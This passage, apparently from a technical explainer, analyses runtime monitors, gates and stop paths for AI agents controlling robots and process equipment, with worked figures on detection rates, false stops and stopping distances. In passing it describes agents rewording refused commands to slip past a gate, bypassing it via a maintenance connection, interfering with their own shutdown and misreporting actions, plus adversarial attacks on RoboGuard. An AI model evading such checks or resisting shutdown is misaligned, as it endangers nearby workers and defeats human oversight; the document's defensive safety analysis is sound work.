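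In one set of simulated buildings, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the language model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints, and 12.8% of the time when it wrote them directly.

In one real trial, the robot had orders to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard set no constraint and let the robot explore. When the robot found someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard produced a new constraint and blocked the approach. RoboGuard therefore rechecks plans during a task, although *Harnessing Embodied Agents* describes it only as a filter applied beforehand. It does not measure the robot's motion, and because it checks plans against a map, it will miss any person the mapping software misses.

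### Checking while the machine acts

During execution, the monitor repeatedly reads the sensors, compares the readings with the limits and the expected progress, and chooses a response. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* lists five responses. The examples apply them to the warehouse robot.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The readings are within limits | The robot is on its route at the right speed |
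| Pause | The problem will probably pass, and waiting is safe | Someone crosses the aisle well ahead |
| Stop | The action should not go on in its present form | The load has shifted on the pallet |
| Roll back | An earlier condition was safer, and the robot can return to it | The robot backs out of a blocked aisle |
| Hand over | The decision needs a person | Two position sensors disagree |

A pause is a hold on an action already under way. Rolling back is the least dependable response, because the machine has to perform a second physical action to reverse the first, and the second may also fail. In the paper's simulation, 53.3% of rollbacks succeeded, and some of the failures occurred because the action couldn't be reversed.

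Limits during execution often include a time. For the tank, a rule could be: whenever the temperature is at or above 78 °C, the heater must be off within 5 seconds and then stay off for at least a minute. Engineers can write this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

`G ( temperature ≥ 78 → F[0,5] G[0,60] heater_off )`

`G` means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if this is true, then". `F[0,5]` means "at some moment within the next 5 seconds", and `G[0,60]` means "at every moment for the next 60 seconds". Suppose the temperature reaches 78 °C at noon. The rule is broken if the heater is still on five seconds later. If the heater goes off after three seconds but comes back on after thirty, it breaks the rule when it comes back on. Every further reading of 78 °C or more starts another timer.

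The monitor should order the heater off immediately and use the five seconds before the deadline to check whether the order worked. The version of temporal logic that RoboGuard uses can't express a deadline in seconds. It can require that the heater eventually turn off, but turning it off a week later would meet that requirement. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their logic may not suit cases where the physical dynamics are critical to safety, and say that designers could substitute another.

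*Harnessing Embodied Agents* tested both kinds of check together on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base, using 1,000 randomised trials for each method. In half of the trials, the agent requested an unauthorised action, such as entering a forbidden zone. The system intercepted 96.2% of these requests and refused no legitimate ones. According to the paper, there were no wrong refusals because the simulation clearly separated permitted from forbidden actions, and some should be expected in real use.

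In the other trials, the action was permitted but something went wrong later, such as the robot using too much force or speed, or a person coming near. Filters that checked actions only before they began detected none of these violations, and every unsafe action continued. The full system detected 61.3% of the violations, and 22.2% of the unsafe actions continued.

These figures largely reflect how the experiment was set up. The filters scored 0% because they could not check anything during execution. One of them was the researchers' own imitation of RoboGuard, which left out the rechecking that the original does. The monitor scored 61.3%, but the researchers had given it a fixed chance of noticing each violation, which was 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the environment. The average is 60%, and the paper itself derives that the detection rate should be near that average. The result therefore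 provides almost no evidence of how well real sensors would detect a real violation.

The fall in unsafe continuation is also hard to interpret. With its sensitivity set to zero, the monitor detected nothing, yet the reported rate of unsafe continuation was 79.6% instead of 100%. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which stays at about 20 percentage points up to a sensitivity of 0.6 and drops below 4 points at 0.8. The monitor starts reacting to nearby people only above 0.7, so cases in which it ignored a person may not have counted as unsafe. If so, the true rate of unsafe continuation is higher than 22.2%. In the main trials, the system detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close, its worst result for any type of violation.

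### False stops and missed hazards

Raising the sensitivity is the obvious way to catch more violations, and at the maximum setting the simulated monitor detected 96.4% of them. But the paper doesn't report the rate of false stops during execution, which could be a serious problem in a real plant.

Suppose a robot arm performs one action every six seconds, or 4,800 in an eight-hour shift, and one action in 100,000 is hazardous. The monitor detects 95% of the hazardous actions and wrongly stops 0.1% of the safe ones, which would be an excellent score on most tests. It makes about 4.8 false stops per shift and one correct stop every 22 shifts, or about 105 false stops for each correct one. It also misses a hazard about once every 417 shifts.

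| Monitor and workload | False stops per shift | True stops per shift | False stops per true stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4.8 | 0.046 | 105 |
| Detects every hazard | 4.8 | 0.048 | 100 |
| Wrongly stops 0.01% of safe actions | 0.48 | 0.046 | 11 |
| Hazards ten times as common | 4.8 | 0.46 | 11 |

Perfect detection of hazards would barely change the ratio of false stops to correct ones, because nearly all actions are safe and even a tiny error rate on them causes more false stops than there are hazards. False stops can reduce safety as well as output, because operators who have seen a hundred in a row will probably expect the next one to be false too, and may restart the arm without looking. Uber also added its one-second delay before braking because of false alarms.

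A designer can reduce false stops by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more hazards. For any given set of information, there is a lowest possible rate of false stops at each rate of missed hazards. *What Can Be Enforced?* applies this classical result from statistics to gates for agents. Combining several judges therefore can't beat the limit if they all use the same information, though better information can lower it.

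The paper tested 23 language-model judges on short instructions, some from users and some from attackers, and used a sample of known violations to set each judge's threshold for blocking. When the target was to miss at most 5% of violations, the procedure set thresholds so low that all 23 judges blocked every instruction. With a target of 10%, one model, Gemma 2 9B, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. The judges saw each instruction without its context, which partly explains these results, and more information could improve them.

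The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that an action is hazardous, *λ* the harm from a missed hazard and *w* the harm from a false stop. If nothing else matters, the monitor should block the action when *λp* is at least *w*(1 − *p*). If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, the monitor should block whenever *p* exceeds about 0.1%.

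### What the agent does after a refusal

That calculation doesn't account for how blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Because of this effect, recordings of unblocked runs can't reliably show how well a gate would control the agent. If the gate stops an agent from heating the tank to 85 °C, the agent might report that it can't finish the batch, or it might ask for 79 °C, which is within the limit, and then try to shut the cooling valve.

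Many evaluations score a monitor on recorded commands, which don't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the hazardous commands in a recording. If the agent gives up after a refusal, 5% of its hazardous commands will get through. If it rewords each refused command and tries up to ten times, with an independent 5% chance of passing each time, about 40% will eventually get through. The true figure could be lower because real attempts aren't independent, or higher if the agent learns from the monitor's reasons for refusing. Attackers who could refine their prompts against a robot protected by RoboGuard succeeded 2.5% of the time when they had access only to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs, and 5.2% when they could also see its internal state and the robot's map.

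*What Can Be Enforced?* includes this effect in the decision rule. The monitor should block when *λp* − *w*(1 − *p*) is at least *Γ*, where *Γ* is the extra later cost expected from blocking the action instead of allowing it. With the same costs as before, if a refusal tends to cause later costs equal to those of four false stops, the threshold rises from about 0.1% to 0.5%. If the agent tends to behave better after a refusal, *Γ* is negative and the threshold falls. Runs in which the gate never blocked anything can't be used to estimate *Γ*.

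The alternative is to run the same tasks with and without the gate, which also shows how much the gate interferes with the agent's work. In the paper's experiments with a software assistant, the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks without a gate and 18.0% with the strict gate, which stopped most attacks. With the more lenient gate, which blocked 12% of calls, the agent completed 24.3% of its tasks, but successful attacks fell by only a third. For equipment, the first such tests should take place in a simulator, because the agent has to be free to propose dangerous actions.

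A monitor can also make better decisions if it keeps a record of what it has already refused. The paper calculated the effect for a simple two-step model of an agent that may retry. With the risk of an unsafe outcome held at 5%, a monitor that used the history of the whole episode had less than half the cost of one that used the same threshold every time. A simple way to use such a record is to limit retries. For example, the gate could hold all further commands and call a person after the third refused attempt at the same goal.

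## How does a monitor's decision reach the equipment?

A monitor's decision has no effect until some part of the chain between the agent and the motors acts on it. That can happen in the agent's own software, at the gate, in the controller, in a separate safety controller, or at the power supply to the actuators. A monitor closer to the agent has more information about the task, but more faults can keep its decision from reaching the machine.

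| Where the verdict takes effect | What it can stop | Information available there | What leaves it powerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | The agent's next step | The goal, the plan and the agent's text | Commands already sent; an agent or attacker that gets around the pause |
| Gate | Any command that has not yet passed | The command, earlier commands and any plant data the gate reads | A second route to the controller; a command already released |
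| Controller | Motion or heating, gradually or at once | Sensor readings and actuator positions on every cycle | A crash, a wrong sensor, or a control program that the agent has changed |
| Separate safety controller | The machine, whatever the ordinary controller commands | A few measurements, such as speed or temperature | A hazard that its sensors do not measure; an output that sticks |
| Power supply to the actuators | The driving force or the heating | None, since a switch only receives an order | A welded contact; momentum, gravity or heat already in the machine |

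Being able to stop the equipment at only one point isn't enough. Suppose the tank holds methanol, which boils at about 65 °C, and the agent requests 70 °C. A gate that checks commands against the batch record can block the request, but the safety thermometer won't trip because its limit is 80 °C. If the heater's relay sticks closed instead, the gate has no command to block, and only a second switch in the power supply will stop the heating.

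The controller suits responses milder than a stop. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) proposes such a response for warehouse robots at Amazon. A robot should slow to 0.5 metres per second or less within two seconds if its sensors degrade or their data differ too much from the training data. The design is still in development, and its figures are targets. A controller protects only while its program is sound. Kersting and Benndorf's agent writes that program, so protection against the agent's mistakes has to come from a component after the controller.

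### Every command must pass the gate

Suppose the warehouse robot receives its routes through a gate but also accepts connections from a maintenance laptop on the same network. An agent that finds the laptop's password can drive the robot directly, bypassing the gate. The system lacks what security engineers call *complete mediation*, which means that every consequential command passes through the check. The usual remedy is to give only the gate the credentials that the robot accepts.

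In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) prove what a gate can guarantee if it has this property and a few others. Their main example is an agent that releases software. They record the state of its work in a Petri net, a diagram in which "places" hold marks and "transitions" add or remove them. A mark might stand for an approval or a unit of budget. Each action is a transition that needs certain marks and may use them up. If each heating of the tank uses up one approval, the agent cannot heat it twice on the same approval, however it words the second request.

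The harness carries out a proposed action only if four checks succeed. The agent's text must name a known action, a validator must accept the details, the necessary marks must be present, and a *supervisor* must permit the action in the present state. The supervisor is a table that a program computes in advance. The program first removes the forbidden states. It then removes every state from which an event that nobody can block, such as an incident or a person's decision, could lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until no such states are left. It also removes states from which the agent could never finish.

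The rule "never heat an unstirred tank" illustrates this calculation. The heater and the stirrer can each be on or off, which gives four states, and the rule forbids the one with the heater on and the stirrer off. The stirrer's motor can fail at any time, so the calculation also removes the state with both on, because a motor failure would lead straight from it to the forbidden state. The heater is off in both remaining states, so the tank can never be heated.

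The calculation is correct: a gate on the agent's commands cannot enforce this rule alone. If an interlock cuts the heater whenever the stirrer stops, a motor failure leads to both being off, and the supervisor can permit heating. (A real relay takes a moment to open, so the rule would need a short tolerance.)

Gu and Zhu's calculation exposed a similar gap in the software release. If an incident freezes all releases after a single-step rollout has started, the supervisor has no later step to refuse. They split the rollout into two steps so that the supervisor can refuse the second. A designer could split a robot's job in the same way, with one permission to drive to the shelf and another to lift the pallet.

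### What the proof assumes

This proof is about the net, but it also holds for the running system under four assumptions. Gu and Zhu show that all four are necessary. The last two rows of the table below together cover one assumption, and the right-hand column gives an example of each failure in the tank.

| Assumption | Failure in the software example | Similar failure on the tank |
|---|---|---|
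| The net starts in the true state | It starts with an approval that no human gave | It starts with a mark for water, but the tank holds methanol |
| Each step in the net matches the real step | The harness treats a command to delete the live database as one to delete a test copy | A command meant for tank 2 goes to tank 1 |
| The forbidden states include every unsafe one | Nobody listed a leaked credential | Nobody listed an overfilled tank |
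| Every consequential action passes the harness | The agent calls the deployment service directly | The agent writes a setpoint through a maintenance connection |
| The harness receives every relevant outside event | An incident freezes releases, but nobody tells the harness | A worker opens a hand valve that has no sensor |

Isolating the agent and withholding credentials can enforce the fourth row, but no such measure enforces the fifth, because it depends on what happens outside the agent. The harness can check the latest status before it admits an action. If it receives an event that does not fit the net, it stops admitting actions and calls a person. An unreported event triggers neither response. This is a bigger problem for equipment than for software, because a leaking pipe or a person in an aisle does not generate a message.

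The second row is also harder to satisfy. Gu and Zhu require an admitted action to take effect together with the update of the net, with no outside event in between. Copying a small file nearly meets this requirement, but heating a tank for 17 minutes does not, so the net would have to represent the start and end of heating as separate events. The proof also does not cover the details of a command, which Gu and Zhu leave to the validator and do not analyse. A request for 700 °C could have the same marks as a request for 70 °C.

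A safe gate can still refuse requests more often than necessary. Suppose a robot can reach its destination directly or through a side room that has a forbidden exit. The agent chooses the room half the time and, once inside, requests the forbidden exit nine times out of ten. A gate that refuses only the exit will refuse an average of 4.5 requests per task, while a stricter gate that refuses entry to the room will refuse an average of one. Gu and Zhu prove that the ratio between these averages has no upper limit. Their calculation assumes that a refusal doesn't change how likely the agent is to make each request, which is often false, but the safety proof does not need that assumption.

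### Process plants: the model proposes, fixed checks decide

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of work for process plants. A language model plans recovery from faults that the plant's existing logic does not cover, but it "never holds execution authority", and the ordinary controllers keep running the plant. The model receives a description of the fault, the plant's state and the relevant engineering data, then proposes an action in a fixed format. A validator accepts the proposal or returns a reason for rejecting it. If the model uses up its permitted attempts, control passes to a fallback that engineers designed beforehand.

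The validator can be symbolic or based on simulation. A symbolic validator checks, for example, that the named valve exists and that the plant can move from its present mode to the proposed one. This is fast and takes little compute, but it would accept a temperature that the plant cannot reach because its cooling is already at full power. A simulation-based validator would catch that by copying the plant's state into a model of the process and running the model forward. This takes longer, so the agent gets fewer attempts.

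Interlocks and the safety instrumented system can override anything the validator has accepted. This matters because "no execution authority" slightly understates the model's influence over the equipment. If the validator approves proposals automatically, the model's choices reach the valves unless the validator finds fault with them, and these can include harmful proposals that the validator fails to catch. The override is reliable only if the agent cannot change an interlock's limit or switch the interlock off.

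Vyas and colleagues also require a log of every proposal, with the validator's verdict and the outcome. They require an explicit boundary between the office and plant networks too, because someone could hide instructions for the model in the text it reads.

The evidence for these designs comes from simulation. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested their design on a simulated batch mixer and stirred reactor, using two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. They report that the agents found valid recovery actions fast enough for both processes. If the agents find no valid action by a deadline, a separate safety system carries out a fixed fail-safe procedure. The timer for that deadline should also run in the safety system, because a crash in the agents' software could otherwise stop both the agents and the timer.

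### A stop path that does not share the agent's failures

If a stop button only sends the agent a message asking it to stop, the agent may not comply. In tests, some agents have interfered with their own shutdown. Safety researchers use *interruptibility* to mean that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop or reverse an agent's actions at any time, through mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that it cannot tamper with. When an agent controls equipment, its actions often cannot be physically reversed.

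Ordinary breakdowns are another reason for this separation. If the monitor runs on the agent's computer, one power failure disables both. An overload can also make stop commands late, even when each component works as designed. In one scenario in Negri's hazard analysis, a system designed for 20 robots has 50, and the delay in processing their surroundings grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. Two monitors that use the same camera can also miss the same person, even if they run on separate computers.

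The chip maker NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in 2026 to provide some of this separation. It runs on a computer module called IGX Thor, which contains a small safety processor alongside the main ones. According to NVIDIA, this processor has its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs, and is physically isolated from the part that runs AI models. NVIDIA also says that it can be used in systems up to SIL 3, the second highest of four safety levels in the standard IEC 61508. For a robot to reach that level, its builder still has to supply suitable sensors, connect the safety processor to the brakes or motor drives, and show that the whole path works.

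Halos also includes a design in which cameras mounted around the worksite monitor the robots. These cameras could cover corners that a robot's own sensors miss. They also add a network link between the cameras and the brakes, and that link can fail.

### When the signal disappears

In another scenario in Negri's analysis, radio interference destroys an emergency-stop order on its way to the robot. The robot's *watchdog*, a timer that reacts when messages stop arriving, does not trip. This could happen if the interference ends before the timer runs out. The robot then receives its next routine message and drives on, with no sign that it has missed an order.

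Negri's remedy is to make the robot acknowledge each safety command. If no acknowledgement arrives within 10 milliseconds, the sender tries again, up to three times. The target is to deliver every command within 50 milliseconds. Retrying helps against brief, random losses but can't guarantee delivery. The four attempts take 40 milliseconds, so interference lasting 100 milliseconds could block them all, and only the sender would detect the failure.

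A safer arrangement is to give the robot a permission to move that expires unless the monitor renews it. Each renewal message is called a *heartbeat*. Suppose the monitor sends one every 100 milliseconds while it detects no problem with the robot's motion. The robot's safety controller restarts a timer at each valid heartbeat and applies the brakes if the timer reaches 350 milliseconds. The brakes slow the loaded robot by 1.5 metres per second every second. These figures are all invented for the example.

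Now the radio link fails while the robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second:

1. If the link fails just after a message has arrived, the robot drives for another 350 milliseconds and covers 53 centimetres.
2. If it fails just before the next message is due, 100 milliseconds have already passed. The robot drives for another 250 milliseconds and covers 38 centimetres.
3. The timer runs out and the safety controller brakes. The robot needs one more second and 75 centimetres to stop, so it travels at most about 1.3 metres after the failure.

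The same thing happens if the monitor crashes, loses power, or detects a hazard and stops renewing the permission. The monitor should still send an explicit stop order, because that usually arrives sooner. If interference destroys the order, the permission expires anyway.

A shorter timeout makes the robot respond sooner but causes more false stops. The table assumes that the radio loses 1% of messages at random during an eight-hour shift.

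| Timeout | Lost messages in a row that cause a stop | Farthest the robot travels before braking | False stops per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 1 | 23 cm | about 2,850 |
| 250 ms | 2 | 38 cm | about 29 |
| 350 ms | 3 | 53 cm | about 0.3 |
| 450 ms | 4 | 68 cm | about 0.003 |

Each additional 15 centimetres cuts false stops by a factor of a hundred. Real radio links do worse, because losses tend to come in bursts. Designers can send heartbeats more often, but a burst that outlasts the timeout will still stop the robot.

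A heartbeat proves only that its sender is running and that the link works. If one part of the monitor's program sends heartbeats while another part checks the camera, the checking can freeze while the heartbeats continue. The monitor should send each heartbeat only after checking new sensor data. A sequence number or timestamp in each message lets the robot reject old copies. When the heartbeat returns after a stop, the robot should not start moving by itself, since someone may have stepped in front of it.

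The safety controller's response when signals stop arriving has to suit the machine. On the tank, the controller could cut the heater but keep the stirrer running. Its timeout could also be much longer, because the tank warms slowly.

### Isolating the agent does not stop the machine

In September 2026, NVIDIA also announced Sentry, a hardware watchdog for AI agents. Its launch post (NVIDIA, 2026) mentions recent incidents in which agents broke out of test environments and some misreported what they had done. Sentry is part of a larger platform whose software, OpenShell, runs agents in restricted environments. Infosecurity Magazine describes Sentry as an optional layer of that platform. Sentry requires supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026).

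Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. NVIDIA (2026) says the processor sits on the agent's only path to its language model, inspects traffic in both directions, and examines the memory in which the agent's program runs. NVIDIA also says Sentry can contain the agent within milliseconds if it crosses a boundary. This design would meet two of the requirements above for traffic between the agent and its model, because the traffic could not bypass the check and the check would not depend on the agent's software. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* adds that Sentry enforces access limits set in advance and is not a universal off switch.

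NVIDIA says energy and robotics companies are working with the platform, so it matters what happens to a machine when Sentry isolates its agent. Suppose the agent sends the warehouse robot to a shelf 60 metres away, and Sentry cuts the agent off 5 milliseconds later, when the robot has moved less than a centimetre. The command stays in force, as it does during any pause of the agent's software, so the robot will drive for another 40 seconds unless something else stops it. If a robot's model runs on an onboard chip, there might be no network path to cut.

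The quarantine therefore needs its own connection to the equipment. One way is to make the robot's heartbeat depend on the quarantine, so that the gate stops renewing the robot's permission to move as soon as Sentry isolates the agent. With the timings above, the robot would stop within about 1.4 seconds, including 5 milliseconds for the isolation.

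## How early must the monitor act?

A stop order protects someone only if the machine comes to rest, or otherwise becomes harmless, before it reaches them. The time this takes has five parts:

- **Sensing:** a camera or thermometer takes a reading and passes it on.
- **Judging:** the monitor compares the reading with its rules. Any deliberate wait counts too, such as the second for which Uber's software withheld the brakes.
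- **Sending:** the verdict travels to the controller or the power switch.
- **Actuating:** the brake closes or the relay opens.
- **Slowing down:** the machine loses its speed, or the heater its stored heat.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long the first two parts took in a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes too close. The system runs a small detection network on two inexpensive RK3588 chips. With one clearly visible worker, preparing the image took an average of 7.5 milliseconds, detecting the person 25, and applying the distance rule 2.4, for a total of about 35. The slowest complete cycle took 58 milliseconds, but the slowest times for the three steps, which did not all occur in the same cycle, add up to 76. A cautious designer would plan for at least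 76 milliseconds, because all three steps could be that slow in one cycle.

Faults can take much longer to detect. To avoid false stops, the same system waits two seconds before it declares a sensor fault, and in that time the warehouse robot covers 3 metres. The second chip is meant to provide monitoring during this delay.

### How delay becomes distance

Suppose the warehouse robot, this time without a load, drives at speed *v*. The first four parts of the response take a total time *t*, during which the robot covers *v·t*. The brakes then reduce its speed by *b* every second, so it stops after *v/b* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, which gives a braking distance of *v*²/(2*b*). The total is:

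`d = v·t + v²/(2b)`

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with *b* = 2 m/s², takes 0.56 metres to brake. If the delay is 0.1 seconds, the robot stops within 0.71 metres. If the delay is 2 seconds, it needs 3.56 metres. Brakes twice as strong would only reduce that to 3.28 metres, because the robot covers most of the distance before it starts to brake. With the original brakes and the same two-second delay, capping the speed at 0.5 metres per second reduces the stopping distance to 1.06 metres.

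If the monitor is slow, the robot must move more slowly, be checked before it moves, or have a faster local device that can stop it without waiting for the monitor. Checking beforehand delays the robot, but the robot stands still during the check. This works better for lasting hazards, such as an overweight load, than for a person who may step into the robot's path a moment later.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a design in which a slow model ranks possible actions by their predicted risk, while a separate "shield" on the robot checks safety in 14 milliseconds. The model's delay affects how good the chosen action is, but only the shield's delay affects whether the robot stays safe. Huang and colleagues avoid the delay of a language model by using it during design to help turn a safety standard into rules, which ordinary code applies when the robot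 runs.

### When the person is moving too

The stopping distance is enough only if the person stands still. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard ISO 13855, covers people who walk or reach towards a machine. It defines the *separation distance* as the minimum distance between a protective device and the hazard that keeps anyone from reaching the hazard before it ends. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, the formula is now:

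`S = K·T + D_DS + Z`

*K* is the speed of approach, which is 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching arm. *T* is the total response time, including the machine's stopping time. *D_DS* is how far a body part can get past the device before the device reacts. *Z* is a margin for problems such as measurement errors and weakening brakes. Older guides write the formula as *S* = *K·T* + *C*, where *C* is a single added distance.

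Suppose a light curtain guards a robot arm. The curtain and its relay respond in 0.05 seconds, the robot stops 0.4 seconds later, and the designer adds 0.05 seconds of tolerance, so *T* is 0.5 seconds. Let *D_DS* be 10 centimetres and *Z* 5 centimetres. At the speed of a person's reaching arm, 2 metres per second, the separation distance is 2 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 1.15 metres. Because this exceeds half a metre, the standard allows the designer to use walking speed, 1.6 metres per second, which gives 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.95 metres. Each further second of response time would add 1.6 metres. The formula doesn't cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, or children under 14.

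Engineers take the highest of ten measurements as *T*. That is reasonable for a relay, whose timing barely varies, but not for a language model. In tests by Bajrami and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's median response time was 4.4 seconds, but one response in twenty took more than 13 seconds. If response times are independent, ten measurements have a 60% chance of missing all of these slow responses.

For a machine that moves, the 2024 edition adds the distance the machine itself travels. If the robot doesn't speed up before braking, that distance is the stopping distance *d* calculated above. The table leaves out *D_DS* and *Z*.

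| Robot's speed and monitor's delay | Robot travels | Person walks | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, 0.1 s | 0.71 m | 1.36 m | 2.07 m |
| 1.5 m/s, 2 s | 3.56 m | 4.40 m | 7.96 m |
| 0.5 m/s, 2 s | 1.06 m | 3.60 m | 4.66 m |
| 0.5 m/s, 0.1 s | 0.11 m | 0.56 m | 0.67 m |

Slowing the robot helps less than you would expect from its shorter stopping distance, because the person keeps walking during the delay. With a two-second delay, even the slow robot needs more than 4.6 metres, and few warehouse aisles have that much room.

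Huang and colleagues' rule can underestimate this effect. They multiply the highest relative speed by the signal delay and add 1.5 times the braking distance. For the warehouse robot with their slowest cycle, this gives about 1 metre. The ISO formula gives 1.9 metres, mainly because it includes the distance the person walks while the robot brakes.

*Speed and separation control* is based on the same calculation. The robot slows down or changes course as people approach, so that its distance from them never falls below the distance needed. With the fast monitor, the warehouse robot can drive at full speed while everyone is well beyond 2 metres away, and it needs only 0.67 metres once it has slowed to 0.5 metres per second.

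A language model is a poor choice for slowing or stopping a robot when a person approaches, because it responds too slowly. The rules in Bajrami and colleagues' benchmark limit the robot to 30% of its speed when a person is within 1 metre and stop it when they are within 0.5 metres. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers the distance between those limits in 0.3 seconds. From 1 metre away, they reach the robot in 0.6 seconds, about half the median response time of the fastest model tested. Measurement errors also matter. In 3 of the 61 violations by cloud models, the measured distance complied with the rules but the true distance did not.

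### Process safety time in a chemical plant

Chemical engineers work with a time limit, called the *process safety time*, instead of a distance. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* (2022) starts the count later, when the measurement reaches the limit that triggers the safety function. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, reconciles the two definitions by dividing the whole period into the time before the trigger and the time available for the response.

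The time available to protect the mixing tank depends heavily on whether it is counted from the failure or from the moment the safety thermometer triggers. Suppose the heater sticks at full power when the water is at 60 °C, the thermometer triggers at 78 °C, and harm begins at 80 °C. The tank warms by about 0.57 °C a minute, so harm begins 35 minutes after the failure but only 3.5 minutes after the trigger. A safety system that took ten minutes to respond to the trigger would act too late, even though ten minutes seems fast compared with 35.

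A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half the process safety time. Dearden calls this somewhat arbitrary. He sees the margin as an allowance for equipment slowing down with age, as valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. Half is the right margin if the response time grows by about 7% a year, compounded over ten years. Until tests give a better figure, he suggests assuming annual growth of 0.5% for electrical parts that should barely change, 2% for clean sensors and valves, and 7% for dirty conditions. At the end of the equipment's service life, the response time must still be no longer than the process safety time minus any delay caused by error in the trigger setting.

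On the tank, the half rule would allow 105 seconds. Suppose the thermometer sits in a sleeve that collects deposits. When new, the thermometer takes 80 seconds to respond and the relay takes 1 second, so the total of 81 seconds meets the rule. After ten years of growth at 7%, the thermometer's response time is 161 seconds. If it may also read half a degree low, the trigger can come 52 seconds late, which leaves 157 seconds for the response. The system then acts too late, although it met the half rule when it was new.

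A language model's response time can increase much sooner than a thermometer's. In one early run by Bajrami and colleagues, Claude's median response time rose from 17.6 seconds to 85 seconds within a single session, because each request contained the whole conversation so far and the provider was not caching the repeated text. A response time measured at the start of a shift may be far too low by the end.

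### How fast are AI monitors?

Language and vision-language models are the slowest monitors in the recent literature. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) tested a robot that captions its camera images and asks a language model whether anything is abnormal. The robot ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, while outside services ran the models. Over 88 measurements, the verdict took 6 to 51 seconds and averaged 20. The slower verdicts typically arrived after the robot had acted. Yet 73% of the people surveyed said the anomaly detection helped them feel safer, so users' confidence is poor evidence that a monitor is fast enough.

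Smaller, specialised models are faster. *Foresight* (2026) takes 183 milliseconds on an H200, a powerful data-centre processor, to predict whether a robot arm's next actions will lead to failure. The last column below gives the highest speed at which the warehouse robot could still stop within 1 metre if the check were the only delay before braking.

| Check | Hardware | Delay | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
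| Local shield (*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*) | Jetson AGX Orin, on the robot | 0.014 s | 2.0 m/s |
| Detection of people (Huang and colleagues) | RK3588 | 0.058 s (slowest) | 1.9 m/s |
| Failure forecast (*Foresight*) | H200 | 0.18 s | 1.7 m/s |
| Ranking of actions by risk (*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*) | Jetson AGX Orin, on the robot | 0.59 s (median) | 1.1 m/s |
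| Local language model applying safety rules (Bajrami and colleagues) | RTX 3090 graphics card | 1.26 s (median) | 0.7 m/s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 applying safety rules (Bajrami and colleagues) | Cloud | 4.9 s (median) | 0.2 m/s |
| Anomaly verdict (*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*) | Raspberry Pi 4 and outside services | 20 s (mean) | 0.05 m/s |

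A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button at an expected signal, and often more than a second to brake for an unexpected obstacle. The cloud models are slower than an attentive human, though boredom does not slow them. Robot controllers are faster than both, and many issue a command every 20 to 50 milliseconds.

Moving the computation off the robot can shorten the delay, but it adds a new way to fail. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, a nearby computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card cut the median delay for ranking actions from 590 to 165 milliseconds, but 0.4% of its decisions missed their 300-millisecond deadline. A robot making decisions continuously at the median rate would have to fall back on its own computer about every 40 seconds.

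Some experiments don't show the effects of a monitor's delay. The safety filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares 200 candidate actions and picks the acceptable one closest to the robot's planned action. This takes about 220 milliseconds, while the controller needs a command every 50. The simulator waited for the filter, so the delay did no harm in the tests, but a real robot and the people around it would have kept moving. A simpler version that switches directly to a safe action takes about a fifth of the time, which is just within the 50-millisecond limit.

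Published delays also tend to leave out the wait between checks. *Foresight* runs once every 16 control steps. If each step lasts 33 milliseconds, the checks are 0.53 seconds apart, so the total delay for a hazard that appears just after a check is about 0.71 seconds instead of 0.18. *vla.cpp* (2026), a study of software for running robot models, describes the same problem in the models themselves, where letting the robot carry out more actions per calculation saves computing time but delays its next look at the scene.

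A monitor can calculate quickly and still raise its alarm late. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a robot model's internal signals to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind the average successful run. The calculation takes little computation because the robot model has already produced the signals. But if a task normally takes 30 seconds and the alarm threshold is a lag of 20%, a robot that was on schedule and then freezes will trigger the alarm only after 6 seconds, however fast the computer is. That delay is acceptable for detecting a stuck robot but too long to protect someone in a robot's path.

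### Gaining time with a forecast

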